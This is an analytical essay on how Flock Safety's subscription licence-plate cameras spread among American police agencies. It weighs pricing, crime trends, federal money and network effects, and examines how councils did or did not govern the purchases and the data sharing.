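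If the imitation rate is 0.38 a year and the independent adoption rate is 0.03, half of the eventual buyers have bought after about 6.6 years. Doubling the independent rate to 0.06, as a low first-year price might do, cuts this to 4.8 years. If a legislature takes five years from the first sale to pass a law, 33% of the eventual buyers have already bought in the slower case and 52% in the faster one. These parameters are illustrative and don't come from data on police departments. The model also assumes that the number of eventual buyers is fixed and that nobody cancels, so it leaves out the decisions that might stop the spread.

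Price may not be the most important influence even within the model. Network effects would raise q, because each purchase gives the remaining towns a better reason to buy. Doubling q to 0.76, with p still at 0.03, shortens the time to half adoption to about 4.2 years.

The result also depends on what prompts the legislature to act. Suppose legislators pay no attention until a third of the eventual buyers have bought, then take two years to pass a law. By then, 55% have bought at the slower adoption rate and 58% at the faster one. The law comes late in both cases, but the low price adds little to the problem because it brings the law forward along with the purchases. A cheap subscription gives buyers a significant lead over legislatures only if legislatures work to a timetable that doesn't speed up when adoption does. That is plausible for bodies with short sessions and crowded agendas, but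 it is an assumption about politics that can't be derived from the diffusion equation.

### The case for letting towns decide

Many economists would start from the opposite presumption, that towns should decide for themselves unless there is a good reason why they shouldn't. Wallace Oates gave this view a formal basis in 1972 with his decentralization theorem. The theorem applies to a public service that affects only the residents of the town that provides it, and that costs the same whether the town or the national government provides it. If each town chooses the amount that is best for its own residents, the result is at least as efficient as any uniform amount the national government could set. Fulton's council wanted five cameras and Bel Aire's wanted none, so any uniform number would have been wrong for at least one of them.

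A national government could in principle set a different amount for each town. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons to doubt that it would. Central officials don't know what people want in each place, and they face political pressure to treat every place alike. He also addressed the common fear that local governments will compete by lowering their standards. A handful of studies looked for such a race to the bottom when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s. None found one, and there was some evidence that states raised their standards instead.

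Local choice also lets places learn from one another. Other places followed Seattle in passing surveillance ordinances, and an article in Lawfare counted such laws in 14 localities. All of them require annual reports on how the police use the technology, and all but one let the council or another body reject a purchase. A single national law would have given the country only one version to learn from. Places don't always learn well, as an article in The New Republic concedes in its defense of local experiment. Its example of what happens when officials don't study what others have done is Ohio, where the state attorney general's office mismanaged the privacy rules for its facial recognition system.

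Crump argues that local governments can fit surveillance policy to local conditions, since communities differ greatly in their crime rates, their political convictions, and the competence and trustworthiness of their police. The Federation of American Scientists' *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021) repeats the argument and adds that the federal government should not undercut local governments. A town with many car thefts and a well-run police department could reasonably want cameras that a town with a history of police abuse would refuse.

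The national alternative may also not exist. Rubinstein, who defends "privacy localism" in the *Washington Law Review*, points out that the US Constitution and statutes do little to limit surveillance in public places, and that federal and state privacy laws don't apply to the records local agencies keep. If those gaps remain, a town that gives up its own rules in the hope of better ones from Congress may end up with no rules.

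### Where pooled data break the theorem

Supporters of local choice have usually stated the main exception themselves. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, wrote that communities, like individuals, should be free to differ "in the absence of externalities". Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, gives two conditions for Oates's result: no externalities and no savings from central provision. Pooled plate records don't meet the first condition, because a town is paying partly for a system that gives other agencies access to its data. They probably don't meet the second either, because one company can run a single database for thousands of agencies more cheaply than each could run its own.

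How badly local decisions fail depends on where their effects fall. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) distinguishes kinds of pollution on this basis. The quality of drinking water often depends only on local waste, so towns can set their own standards. Global warming depends on total emissions, wherever they occur, so no town can control its own exposure. Most pollution is like smoke that drifts across a boundary, and the harm depends on which places emit and how much. A camera whose records never leave the local police station is close to the drinking-water case, although it also photographs visitors. A camera whose records can be searched across a network is more like smoke. A Bel Aire driver's exposure depends on which other towns have cameras, and Wichita's cameras matter far more than those of a town in Texas. The thousand-town example is simpler because it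 assumes equal harm to everyone.

Pooling also weakens the argument from local knowledge. A council may know whether its own police are trustworthy, but it can't know this about thousands of other departments that may search its records. Crump's argument is therefore much stronger for putting up cameras than for connecting them. Local experiments are limited in a similar way, because the first ten towns to connect their cameras can find out whether they recover more stolen cars, but not what happens when departments across the country can search their records. In the thousand-town example, the buyers would report good results until more than half the towns had joined.

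A central decision would not necessarily be better. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, review a model in which local choice is better when effects on neighbors are weak and central choice is better when they are strong. They also describe models in which communities reach an efficient result without central intervention, in one case by making voluntary payments to each other, but suggest that these may be "idiosyncratic exceptions". Bargaining would be difficult here because 1,000 towns make 499,500 pairs. Police departments could more easily trade access to each other's records, but they would be bargaining only over the benefits to police, not the effects on drivers. Koethenbuerger found that stronger effects on neighbors can narrow the advantage of central choice, provided that local governments would spend more than the central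 one. But his result concerns public services that benefit neighbors, so it applies to the $30 of useful data and not to the $20 of harm.

If the useful data matter more, separate towns may buy too few cameras, because each ignores what its records are worth to the others. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is a matching grant, which pays part of the local cost in proportion to what the town spends. This gives federal grants for plate readers a reasonable economic justification. But if officials count the benefit to other police departments and ignore the harm to other towns' residents, the grants could pay for a network that leaves everyone worse off.

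Oates's rule was to assign a service to the lowest level of government that covers everyone who benefits from it or pays for it. That level is roughly the town for a camera that only the local police can search, the state for statewide search, and the federal government for nationwide search. He also warned that a uniform national standard is generally not the efficient answer when effects cross boundaries. Congress could therefore set rules for searches across state lines and still let Fulton and Bel Aire make different choices about cameras.

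## How fast did cloud license-plate readers spread, and was price the reason?

American police used license plate readers for years before Flock Safety began renting them in 2017. The Border Patrol had readers in the late 1990s, and police departments adopted them in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). How far the readers had spread when manufacturers sold them outright helps show what subscription pricing added.

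### Plate readers before Flock

Reaves (2015), in *Local Police Departments, 2013*, estimated from a federal survey that 17% of local departments, about 2,000, had plate readers in 2013. The share varied by department size.

| Residents served | Departments | Share with plate readers, 2013 | Departments without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 329 | 79% | About 70 |
| 25,000 to 99,999 | 1,324 | 52% | About 640 |
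| 10,000 to 24,999 | 1,986 | 24% | About 1,510 |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 8,688 | 8% | About 8,010 |

Most big cities had readers already, and nearly four-fifths of the departments without them served fewer than 10,000 people.

Koper, Willis and colleagues (2019) surveyed agencies with a hundred or more officers and found that at least two-thirds had readers, more than triple the share ten years earlier. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* dates that share to 2016, the year before Flock opened, so Flock's prices can't explain it. Koper and colleagues thought the likely causes were federal and state funding, advocacy by police leaders and the technology's intuitive appeal. The agencies averaged about eight readers each, but a few cities had many more. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment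 on Criminal Investigations*, studied Charlotte, North Carolina, after it installed a fixed network of nearly 100 readers.

By 2020, every police department serving more than a million residents used license-plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Among sheriffs' offices, use varied with size as much as it had among police departments in 2013. *Sheriffs' Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) reports that 90% of offices with 500 or more deputies used readers, compared with only about 4% of those with 24 or fewer. The figure for small offices is imprecise, but it suggests that Flock sold to few of them in its first three years.

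Duong (2024), in *In Brief*, a Colorado state summary, gives a much higher figure for 2020 of 65% of local police departments, which would be nearly four times the 2013 share. The 65% is probably the share of officers who worked in departments with readers. In the same federal survey, 20% of sheriffs' offices had readers, but those offices employed 61% of deputies.

### What Flock rented out

Garrett Langley founded Flock after police in Atlanta could not solve a property crime for lack of evidence. He learned that police can often solve such cases with a plate number, but that the readers then on sale cost too much to cover a whole county. This account comes from *Flock Safety* (Steirn, 2023), a profile written for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. The profile is favorable and relies heavily on company figures.

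Flock sold first to homeowner associations, the private bodies that manage many American housing developments and charge residents fees. They still made up more than 40% of its business in 2021. Flock offered them a cheaper camera that uploaded more slowly and didn't send the police instant alerts. Associations can buy cameras without a council vote and aren't bound by public purchasing rules, so Flock's early growth needed neither subscription pricing nor decentralized procurement. Associations could also share their cameras with local police, which let a department start using Flock before its city paid for anything. Techdirt's *License Plate Reader Company Continues Expansion Into Private Neighborhoods* reports that some police officers helped the company reach associations.

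Steirn gives the price in early 2023 as at least $2,400 per camera per year, plus $350 for installation. For this, Flock put up a pole with a solar panel and a camera that could cover two lanes. The fee included the cellular connection, maintenance, software updates and storage of the images, which Flock deleted after 30 days. When the company brought out a better camera, it replaced the old one for free. A department that had bought its readers kept the old ones until it could afford to replace them.

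Flock claimed that a city could put up twenty times as many of its readers as of leading competitors' for the same money. If a competitor's reader cost $20,000 to buy, the ratio is about seven in the first year, and ten years of Flock's fees come to more than the purchase price. But this comparison leaves out the work that Flock's bundle spared a small department, which might have had nobody to do it.

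### How fast Flock grew

Published figures for Flock measure different things, and most of them probably come from the company. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams wrote in City Journal in 2026 that its cameras were in more than 6,000 communities. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* gives the number of cameras instead.

| Date | Count | What it counts | Source |
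|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 2,000 | Law enforcement agencies | Steirn |
| Early 2023 | 2,500 | Communities, including those agencies | Steirn |
| 2024 | Over 4,000 | Cities | Company figure |
| 2026 | Over 6,000 | Communities | City Journal |
| 2026 | About 120,000 | Cameras | Reason Foundation |

A "community" could be a city, a county or a private neighborhood. If a city's police and three of its homeowner associations all subscribe, it is unclear whether they count as one community or four. If the definition stayed the same, Flock added about 430 communities a year up to early 2023 and nearly 1,000 a year after that.

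The 2,000 police agencies using Flock in early 2023 were about 11% of the national total, and roughly matched the number of local departments that had any brand of reader in 2013. Flock reached that number in under six years, while the older manufacturers together had probably needed a decade or more. But Flock had the easier task, because by then many police chiefs had used a plate reader or knew somebody who had.

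The number of cameras per customer changed at least as much. Dividing 120,000 cameras by 6,000 communities gives about twenty each, compared with eight per large agency in the earlier survey. The median agency had six Flock cameras in its first month and 23 after a year, according to figures from Mourtgos and Adams's study of 216 agencies, reported in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West, 2026). At $2,500 per camera, the annual bill would have risen from $15,000 to $57,500. Some departments may have started small, liked the results and asked for more. Others may have been waiting for cameras their councils had already approved, since agencies typically rolled out their cameras over several months.

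### Comparisons that help isolate price

The survey by Koper and colleagues came before most of Flock's growth, and Mourtgos and Adams measured crime rather than purchasing, so neither study identifies the effect of subscription pricing. Other products offer indirect evidence, since some were cheap without a subscription and others were sold by subscription but did not spread widely.

Stun guns are the most difficult case for the claim about subscriptions, because they spread quickly even though departments generally bought them outright, for around $1,000 each. Reaves reports that the share of local departments authorizing Tasers and similar weapons rose from 7% in 2000 to 60% in 2007 and 81% in 2013. More than 6,000 departments adopted them between 2000 and 2007, about three times as many agencies as Flock signed in its first six years. Even among departments serving fewer than 2,500 people,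 75% authorized them by 2013. Police technology can therefore spread quickly through small departments without a subscription if a department can start with a small purchase.

The closest comparison for Flock's plate readers is Vigilant, a Motorola subsidiary that sold to police in the same years, when both companies faced the same crime rates and grant programs. In an August 2021 interview that Steirn cites, a former Flock executive said Vigilant still required police to buy their cameras, which cost more up front. Flock was taking business from Vigilant. But the executive also credited Flock's search tools and database, and said Vigilant sometimes won in the north, where Flock's solar panels got too little sun, or because it took better pictures at night. One former insider's account is weak evidence, but price clearly didn't decide every sale. Motorola later offered Plano a subscription,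 which suggests it thought the terms mattered too.

The lowest-priced option didn't win either. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new plate reader, but as little as $50 per camera for software that reads plates through cameras a department already owns. That $2,500 subscriptions sold anyway suggests price alone didn't drive sales, although the software required suitable cameras and somebody to connect and maintain the system. The software also shows that technical advances had made plate reading cheaper, so prices would probably have fallen even if every company had kept selling its equipment outright.

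ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire, shows that selling a technology by subscription is not enough to make it spread widely. It has typically charged cities $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile per year. At those rates, covering three square miles would cost at least $195,000 a year, as much as 78 Flock cameras. Reaves found gunshot detection of any brand in 4% of local departments in 2013, including half of those serving a million or more people. Brooks found it in 4% of sheriffs' offices in 2020. A high price may have kept it out of small towns, but so may a lack of gunfire. Doubts about its usefulness probably also discouraged buyers. A research summary in *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) describes a very high rate of false alarms and little evidence that the system reduces gun violence or leads to more arrests, although it has shortened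 hospital response times in some places.

PredPol is a better test of whether a low price drives adoption. Its software predicted where crimes would occur, and a subscription could cost less than a handful of plate readers. Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for its first year, according to a 2023 investigation by the news site The Markup. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions that reporters checked there matched a crime of the predicted type, and a police captain said the department had hardly used the software. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. It failed despite police interest in the idea. In 2020, 12% of sheriffs' offices told the federal survey that they used data for predictive policing, and Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* describes the approach as having once been "all the rage".

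An officer can see that a plate reader works when it flags a stolen car and a patrol stops the driver. When a predicted crime doesn't happen, it is much harder to tell whether the software worked, because the patrol may have prevented the crime or the prediction may have been wrong. That difference probably helped Flock keep customers that PredPol would have lost at the same price.

These comparisons support only the narrower claim that a low first bill probably helped Flock reach small departments and place more cameras with each customer. Annual subscription billing was one way to keep that bill low, but stun guns spread without it, and PredPol failed even though it billed annually.

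### Crime, money and staff

Flock's fastest growth followed a rise in crime. *About Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)*, a document in the council papers of Bay City, Texas, promoted the cameras by citing a 30% increase in homicides from 2019 to 2020, the largest one-year rise on record. Car theft also rose sharply nationwide after 2019. In Mourtgos and Adams's data, agencies that adopted Flock tended to serve more people, have more vehicle theft and make arrests in a smaller share of cases than agencies that didn't. Flock's prices were similar across the country, so price can't explain these differences, but a crime problem plausibly can.

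Crime explains the later years less convincingly. Vehicle theft was falling nationally by 2025, but Flock kept adding communities. A town might have bought cameras because its neighbors had, or because a request made during the surge took years to approve.

The federal government also gave states and local governments $350 billion through the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021. They had until the end of 2024 to commit the money and could spend some of it on police technology. Price might have mattered little to a town that could use this money for a few years of plate readers. Renewals would help separate the effect of price from that of federal money, since a town that kept its cameras after the money ran out must have thought them worth the fee. But privacy disputes led to many cancellations in the same years, so a low renewal rate wouldn't show that towns had bought the cameras because of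 the federal money.

Departments were also short of officers. Police Chief Magazine reported that sworn staff fell nearly 5% over three years. Small-town departments spent about $109,000 per officer in 2020, enough to rent more than forty cameras for a year. A chief with a vacancy could therefore offer the council many cameras for the salary of the missing officer, which was already in the operating budget. Cameras are an imperfect substitute because someone still has to stop the car. Mourtgos and Adams say that few stolen cars are recovered through camera alerts partly because an officer must be free to respond.

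Charging a low annual fee also requires someone else to pay for the equipment up front. Flock raised $150 million in February 2022 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, which was 36 to 73 times the annual revenue that Steirn estimated for early 2023. Investors who paid that much were betting on growth, and their money could pay for cameras and sales staff long before the fees came in. A company without such backing might have offered the same contract but grown much more slowly.

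Flock's network makes the effect of price even harder to isolate. The technology head of one Utah police department told an interviewer that the department paid for 52 cameras but could also search 141 belonging to homeowner associations and 988 belonging to other departments. At $2,400 each, its own cameras cost about $125,000 a year, or roughly $106 for each camera it could search if the three counts don't overlap. A department with no subscribers nearby would have paid the same fee for access to far fewer cameras.

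If network effects drove adoption, new customers should cluster around existing ones, because a nearby camera is more likely than a distant one to photograph a local suspect's car. A low national price would not by itself produce clusters. But clusters could also arise because neighboring police chiefs talk to each other and often face the same car thieves. A better test would use dated contracts from a whole state, along with records from towns that considered cameras and refused them.

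### Did the cameras work well enough to sell themselves?

Early trials gave little support to the idea that towns rented plate readers because they reduce crime. In a randomized trial, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent patrol cars with readers into areas where many cars were stolen and detected no effect on theft. A trial in Arizona led to more arrests and more recovered cars, but no fall in theft. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department site that rates crime programs, classes plate readers as "Ineffective" as a deterrent. However, both trials tested readers on patrol cars, which cover a road only while the car is there.

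Flock claimed in late 2022 that its technology helped to solve about 5% of reported crime in the United States, and raised the figure to 10% in February 2024. Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* puts the total at 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the research for the 10% figure, and two outside academics oversaw it. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later told a reporter that he "would have done things much differently" (Koebler 2024, *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). He had found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

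The 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with national crime statistics. According to the FBI, police solved about 37% of violent crimes and 12% of property crimes in 2022, or roughly 16% of the two combined. For the 10% figure to be right, Flock would have to have helped solve more than half of all the crimes that police solved, even though most police agencies were not its customers.

A 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams provides much better evidence. It follows 216 agencies that switched on Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023, and compares the change in each agency's monthly crime figures with the change at agencies that had no Flock cameras or didn't have them yet. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says that the company supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research or influence its design. The table gives the first-year results, with the complications West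 describes.

| Outcome | Change after installation | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down 11% | Thefts were already falling in the four months before |
| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | None as serious, since earlier trends were similar |
| Share of vehicle thefts leading to an arrest | Up 15.9% | The rise began three months before |
| Time to recover a car, among cars recovered | Down 0.28 days at the median | No improvement across all stolen cars |

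Cameras can't reduce theft before they are switched on. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, which could explain some of the early change. Only 168 of the 216 agencies appear in the data both before and after installation. West has a stake in the argument because he works for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over Flock cameras, but his objection to the 11% figure is sound. The 5.2% estimate is more credible because agencies with and without Flock had similar trends beforehand. West accepts that this estimate could reflect a real effect of the cameras.

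An effect of that size would be worth more to towns with more car theft. Suppose a town has 40 vehicle thefts a year and rents ten cameras for $25,000. It pays about $5,700 per theft prevented if thefts fall by 11%, and about $12,000, more than many stolen cars are worth, if they fall by 5.2%. A city with 400 thefts would pay a tenth as much per theft prevented, if ten cameras could reduce theft there by the same percentage. Flock reports that the reduction was concentrated in places that began with the most theft. The cameras may also help solve other crimes, a benefit these figures leave out. Even so, reduced car theft is a weak explanation for adoption in small, quiet towns.

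San Francisco shows how easily a city can give the cameras too much credit for a fall in crime. Car thefts there fell by almost 59% between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2026, according to NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026). The district attorney calls new technology one of the most important causes. But the city began installing Flock cameras only in March 2024. By then it already had a tougher prosecutor, and in 2023 the police had added patrols in tourist areas and used bait cars to catch organized thieves.

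Most of Flock's customers signed up before anyone had a national estimate of how fixed cameras affect car theft. The National Policing Institute says police adopted plate readers in "a relatively low information environment". A department could rely on its own officers' successes, a neighboring chief's opinion or the company's figures, but none of these would show what would have happened without the cameras. This uncertainty favors renting, because a town that rents loses less if the cameras turn out not to work.

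## Was the spread of plate readers ungoverned?

Someone in each town had to sign for the plate readers, sometimes a council after months of hearings and sometimes a police sergeant. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happened, so we can't reliably estimate the rate from the documented cases.

### Contracts without a vote

Pine Plains, a small town in Dutchess County, New York, is an extreme example. In February 2025, a police sergeant signed a two-year, $80,000 contract for nine plate readers and two video cameras. The New Pine Plains Herald reports that the town board acknowledged the contract only a year later, after the paper asked about pink survey marks around the town. At $40,000 a year, the contract would have taken more than a quarter of the police department's $148,000 budget. The town normally controls such spending by approving vouchers, but Flock had not yet sent an invoice.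 The board declared the contract void. The town supervisor denied discussing the contract with Flock, but the company and the county's district attorney said he had been involved. The sergeant said he would never have signed anything on his own.

The city manager of Sedona, Arizona, signed for the cameras under her delegated authority, and the city installed 11 of them in the summer of 2025. The project had never been on a council agenda. According to Sedona Red Rock News, the manager thought the council expected the cameras because of discussions in 2024. *City Manager memo to council accuses Sedona Mayor Jablow of manipulation*, from the same newspaper, reports that she had suggested raising the project at a council meeting, but the mayor emailed back, "I would rather not make it public because it's police related".

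Coralville, Iowa, is harder to classify. Its police chief signed a two-year, $36,000 contract in May 2025. *All the Chief's Men*, an article by van Pelt on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, traces the purchase through public records and recorded meetings. Before the chief signed, the council had heard only brief mentions of a plate-reading system in presentations on a $104 million budget. The city's purchasing policy generally required competitive bids and council approval of contracts. The mayor argued that the council had approved the cameras as a budget line, but another member said the contract should have come to the council first. The site, which campaigns against the cameras, concludes that the purchase was unlawful, but many routine purchases are voted on only as part of a whole budget.

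Subscriptions can also continue without a vote. Troy, New York, began a pilot in 2021 that grew to 26 cameras, and the council says nobody consulted it about installing them, according to Jalopnik's *Flock License Plate Readers Drive Small Town Into A State Of Emergency*. The contract renewed automatically at the end of March 2026. The council president argued that the renewal was invalid because city leaders had not received enough notice, and said the council would tell the city auditor not to pay. The mayor then declared a public safety emergency, as WAMC's *Troy mayor declares public safety emergency amid Flock camera debate* (2026) reports, and used it to pay Flock $78,000. In September, the council passed a law that would let it overturn such declarations, which the mayor promised to veto, according to WAMC's *Troy City Council limits mayor's emergency powers after Flock dispute* (2026).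 Annual renewal doesn't guarantee opponents another vote, because when it is automatic they have to notice the deadline and act before it.

### Councils that voted

Many councils approved their cameras. The council in Everett, Washington, approved a one-year, $225,000 contract in May 2024, according to the City of Everett's *Flock Group Inc. 6/7/2024* (2024). Santa Ana, California, approved a three-year agreement a year later, according to the City of Santa Ana's *FLOCK GROUP, INC* (2025). In Palm Springs, California, the council voted for Flock in December 2024 and later voted unanimously to add crime-analysis software, The Palm Springs Post reports.

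Some of these votes followed serious opposition. In Huntington, West Virginia, more than fifty people spoke against a $2.1 million package of cameras, gunshot detectors and drones before the council approved it 6-4, according to the ACLU of West Virginia's *Huntington sued following approval of Flock contract*. Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* reports that no resident spoke in favor at the meeting where Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract. In Cleveland, three of the four members present at a first committee hearing voted against an extension. The committee later supported a shorter extension with limits on sharing data outside the city, and the full council passed it, according to WYSU (2026).

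| Place | Cost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Bel Aire, Kansas | $12,500 a year | Council, which refused |
| Fulton, Missouri | About $15,000 a year | Council |
| Coralville, Iowa | $18,000 a year | Police chief, after a budget vote |
| Pine Plains, New York | $40,000 a year | Police sergeant; the supervisor's role is in dispute |
| Troy, New York | $78,000 | Mayor, by emergency declaration |
| Everett, Washington | $225,000 for one year | Council |
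| Huntington, West Virginia | $2.1 million | Council |

The large contracts in the table went before councils, which fits the claim about low prices. But elected members also voted on the two cheapest contracts, while a sergeant signed for one that cost three times as much as Bel Aire's. Among small purchases, local rules and whether anyone followed them seem to have mattered more than price.

A council can also vote on parts of a project without voting on the contract. In May, according to a timeline in the Bandera Bulletin, the council of Bandera, Texas, approved a state grant application that included exploring a partnership with Flock. Five months later it approved an agreement to put plate readers beside state roads. Both votes were public, but a member who supported the grant could reasonably have expected another chance to consider the cameras themselves.

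### How Denver got five free months

Denver's council must approve any contract above $500,000. The city installed 111 Flock cameras at 70 intersections in 2024 as a pilot, and in 2025 Mayor Mike Johnston's administration proposed extending the contract by two years for $666,000. Residents feared that federal immigration agents would use the data. On May 5, 2025, the council rejected the extension 12-0. The mayor's office had asked members to vote no that day, so the vote was less of a defeat for him than it sounds. *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (Axios, 2025) reports that the office already planned to extend the pilot while a task force studied the cameras.

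The cameras stayed on under two extensions, and the council voted on neither. Westword's *Flock No! Fear of AI Cameras Brings Hundreds* reports that Johnston signed a $498,500 extension in early August and that critics thought the sum was deliberately set just below the limit. That extension ran through October. On October 22, hours before a town hall meeting called to oppose the cameras, Johnston announced another five months at no charge, until March 31, 2026. Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*, a reprint of a Denver Post article, explains that the free extension avoided the need for a vote.

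The August figure of $498,500 was probably the running total for the whole contract. The rejected offer works out at $3,000 per camera per year, or $333,000 a year for all 111 cameras. At that rate, $498,500 is far too much for three months but almost exactly the cost of 18 months, which is about the time from May 2024, when the cameras went up, to the end of October 2025. If that is right, one more paid month, at about $27,750, would have taken the total past $500,000 and required a vote. Five free months would have cost Flock roughly $139,000 in fees.

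The October announcement also changed the terms for sharing Denver's data. More than 80 Colorado law enforcement agencies and four FBI agents had been able to search it, according to Denver7's *Denver bans sharing of license plate reader data with the feds*. Outside agencies would now lose access unless they signed an agreement not to share data with the federal government for immigration enforcement, and Flock would owe $100,000 for each improper release. Councilwoman Sarah Parady replied that Flock had always offered a version without the shared network and that Denver had originally signed up for that version, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025).

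Accounts differ on when these terms became binding. Hoodline's *Denver's License Plate Spy Cameras Keep Rolling Without a Signed Deal* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting, describes a verbal agreement that the city had not yet put into a signed contract. But according to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*, when the city auditor refused to countersign the contract, the mayor's office said it had already taken effect when the mayor signed it. Neither article gives the date of that signature. Nine of the council's 13 members had asked the auditor not to sign. In refusing, he cited the city's potential liability. He also found that 80% of the people with access to the data worked outside Denver's safety department.

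Johnston dropped Flock in February 2026 and proposed a one-year, $150,000 contract with Axon for fifty cameras. Although the price was far below the limit, this contract went to the council, which approved it 7-6 on March 31, The Denver Gazette (2026) reports. The city removed the Flock cameras the same day.

In Denver, an elected mayor made the decisions in public and the council knew enough to object, so this was not a case of police buying equipment without elected officials' knowledge. But the council's power over spending did not extend to a service the vendor was willing to provide for free. A surveillance ordinance would have closed that gap. Some members opposed the Axon contract partly because the city's task force had not yet finished drafting such rules.

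### What councils knew about network search

Flock's customers can share their data with agencies they select, participating agencies across their state, or participating agencies nationwide. A council that approves cameras may not know which of these settings the police will use, and in Mountain View, California, the police did not know either.

Mountain View's city council approved a Flock contract in May 2024. California law barred the police from sharing plate data with agencies in other states, and the department's policy required prior approval for each agency inside the state. Both limits failed, according to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026).

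Flock turned on nationwide search for the first camera from August to November 2024 without the department's permission or knowledge. Agencies the police had not approved could use statewide search on 29 of the city's 30 cameras until January 5, 2026.

About 75 California agencies had permission to search Mountain View's license plate data. More than 250 others ran roughly 600,000 searches between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). That number overstates how much agencies focused on Mountain View, because one statewide query counts as a search of every participating city's cameras. But the city can't rule out that the nationwide searches found local drivers, because Flock kept no records for the months when those searches took place.

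The police had audited the system regularly, but they had concentrated on their own officers' searches. They found the outside searches in a deeper review, prompted partly by a records request that the Voice had first made the previous July. The council ended the contract in February 2026. Its original vote was uninformed in the sense that members did not know who else could search the data. Careful questions would not necessarily have helped, because the council had approved a system with limits on sharing and the police believed that the limits worked.

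Denver officials disagree about when nationwide search ended. The police say they disabled it on April 8, 2025, about a month before the council's vote. Parady said agencies nationwide could reach the data until July, and that Flock had put Denver on the national network without asking. Westword reported that the city left the network on the day of the October town hall. If the police are right, the department had already reduced the risk that the council was debating in May.

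Sometimes the information was in the contract. Dunwoody, Georgia, had an agreement that let Flock use the city's camera network for sales demonstrations. When a Flock employee accessed a camera at a local community center, the mayor was "concerned and perplexed", according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). The council removed the provision from the new agreement before approving it.

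Flock generally replies that each customer owns its data and decides who may search it. Its representatives told Sedona's council in August 2025 that the city would have full control. Later that month, Flock acknowledged that it had allowed US Customs and Border Protection to access locally collected data, and several council members felt misled, as KNAU's *Sedona council permanently ends license plate camera program* (2025) reports.

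The reply is partly right. Denver did leave nationwide search, and a Flock official told Coralville's council that a department could stop sharing with another agency at any time if it disliked a search in the audit log. But van Pelt estimates that at least 10,000 nationwide searches a day include Coralville's cameras. At ten seconds each, reviewing the log entries would take almost 28 hours a day. Leaving the network also has a drawback, because when Denver's police disabled nationwide search, they limited their own searches as well as other agencies'.

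A customer's control also ends once another agency has the data. Mountain View had approved the police in El Cajon, who ran about 7,000 searches in the year to December 2025. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. No sharing setting prevents an officer with access from running a search for someone without it.

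### Searches by agencies that bought nothing

Some agencies searched Flock's network without buying its cameras or holding a paid contract. *Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock's National Database Through No-Cost Deals* (Markovich, 2026), an investigation for the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting, found eight such agencies in Arizona, which had run more than 110,000 searches in total. Some had free agreements with Flock, and others got access through another agency. Officials said that in some cases Flock had approached them with the offer.

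The center used about four years of search logs that Have I Been Flocked had collected from public records requests. It checked whether each Arizona agency in the logs had a camera contract, then asked those without one how they had gained access. The true total is probably much higher, because the site has logs from only a fraction of Flock's customers.

Phoenix accounted for more than 100,000 of the searches. Its police chief signed a free agreement with Flock in June 2021 that never went to the city council, and more than 200 officers used the access it provided. The department already had Motorola's plate readers and access to that company's national search tool. A city spokesperson said Flock's data had helped to solve murders and find missing people. Phoenix let the agreement expire in the summer of 2026, but its officers could still search for months afterward because Flock was slow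 to remove their access.

Phoenix's access is stronger evidence of ungoverned spread than any of the camera purchases. Phoenix had no subscription, no equipment and no bill that could have triggered a vote, yet its officers could search cameras that other towns had paid for. Those towns may have carefully debated their own cameras, but they had no vote on the agreement with Phoenix. The case also weakens the subscription-pricing explanation, since Phoenix gained access without a subscription. Counts of Flock's paying customers therefore understate how many agencies could use the network.

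### The rules that already existed

Several states passed statutes on plate readers before Flock opened in 2017. By 2022, the National Conference of State Legislatures listed 16 states with such statutes.

| State | Year passed | Limit on keeping ordinary records | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2013 | 150 days | Agencies must compile usage statistics for the public |
| California | 2015 | None for local police | Public comment before a program starts, a published policy, limits on sharing |
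| Minnesota | 2015 | 60 days | Independent audit every two years |
| New Hampshire | 2016 | Three minutes | |
| Georgia | 2018 | 30 months | |
| Illinois | 2023 | None | No sharing for immigration or abortion enforcement |

The early laws came before most small departments had bought plate readers, but most big-city departments already had them. If any state law counts as a collective decision, the last part of the claim is false in these states.

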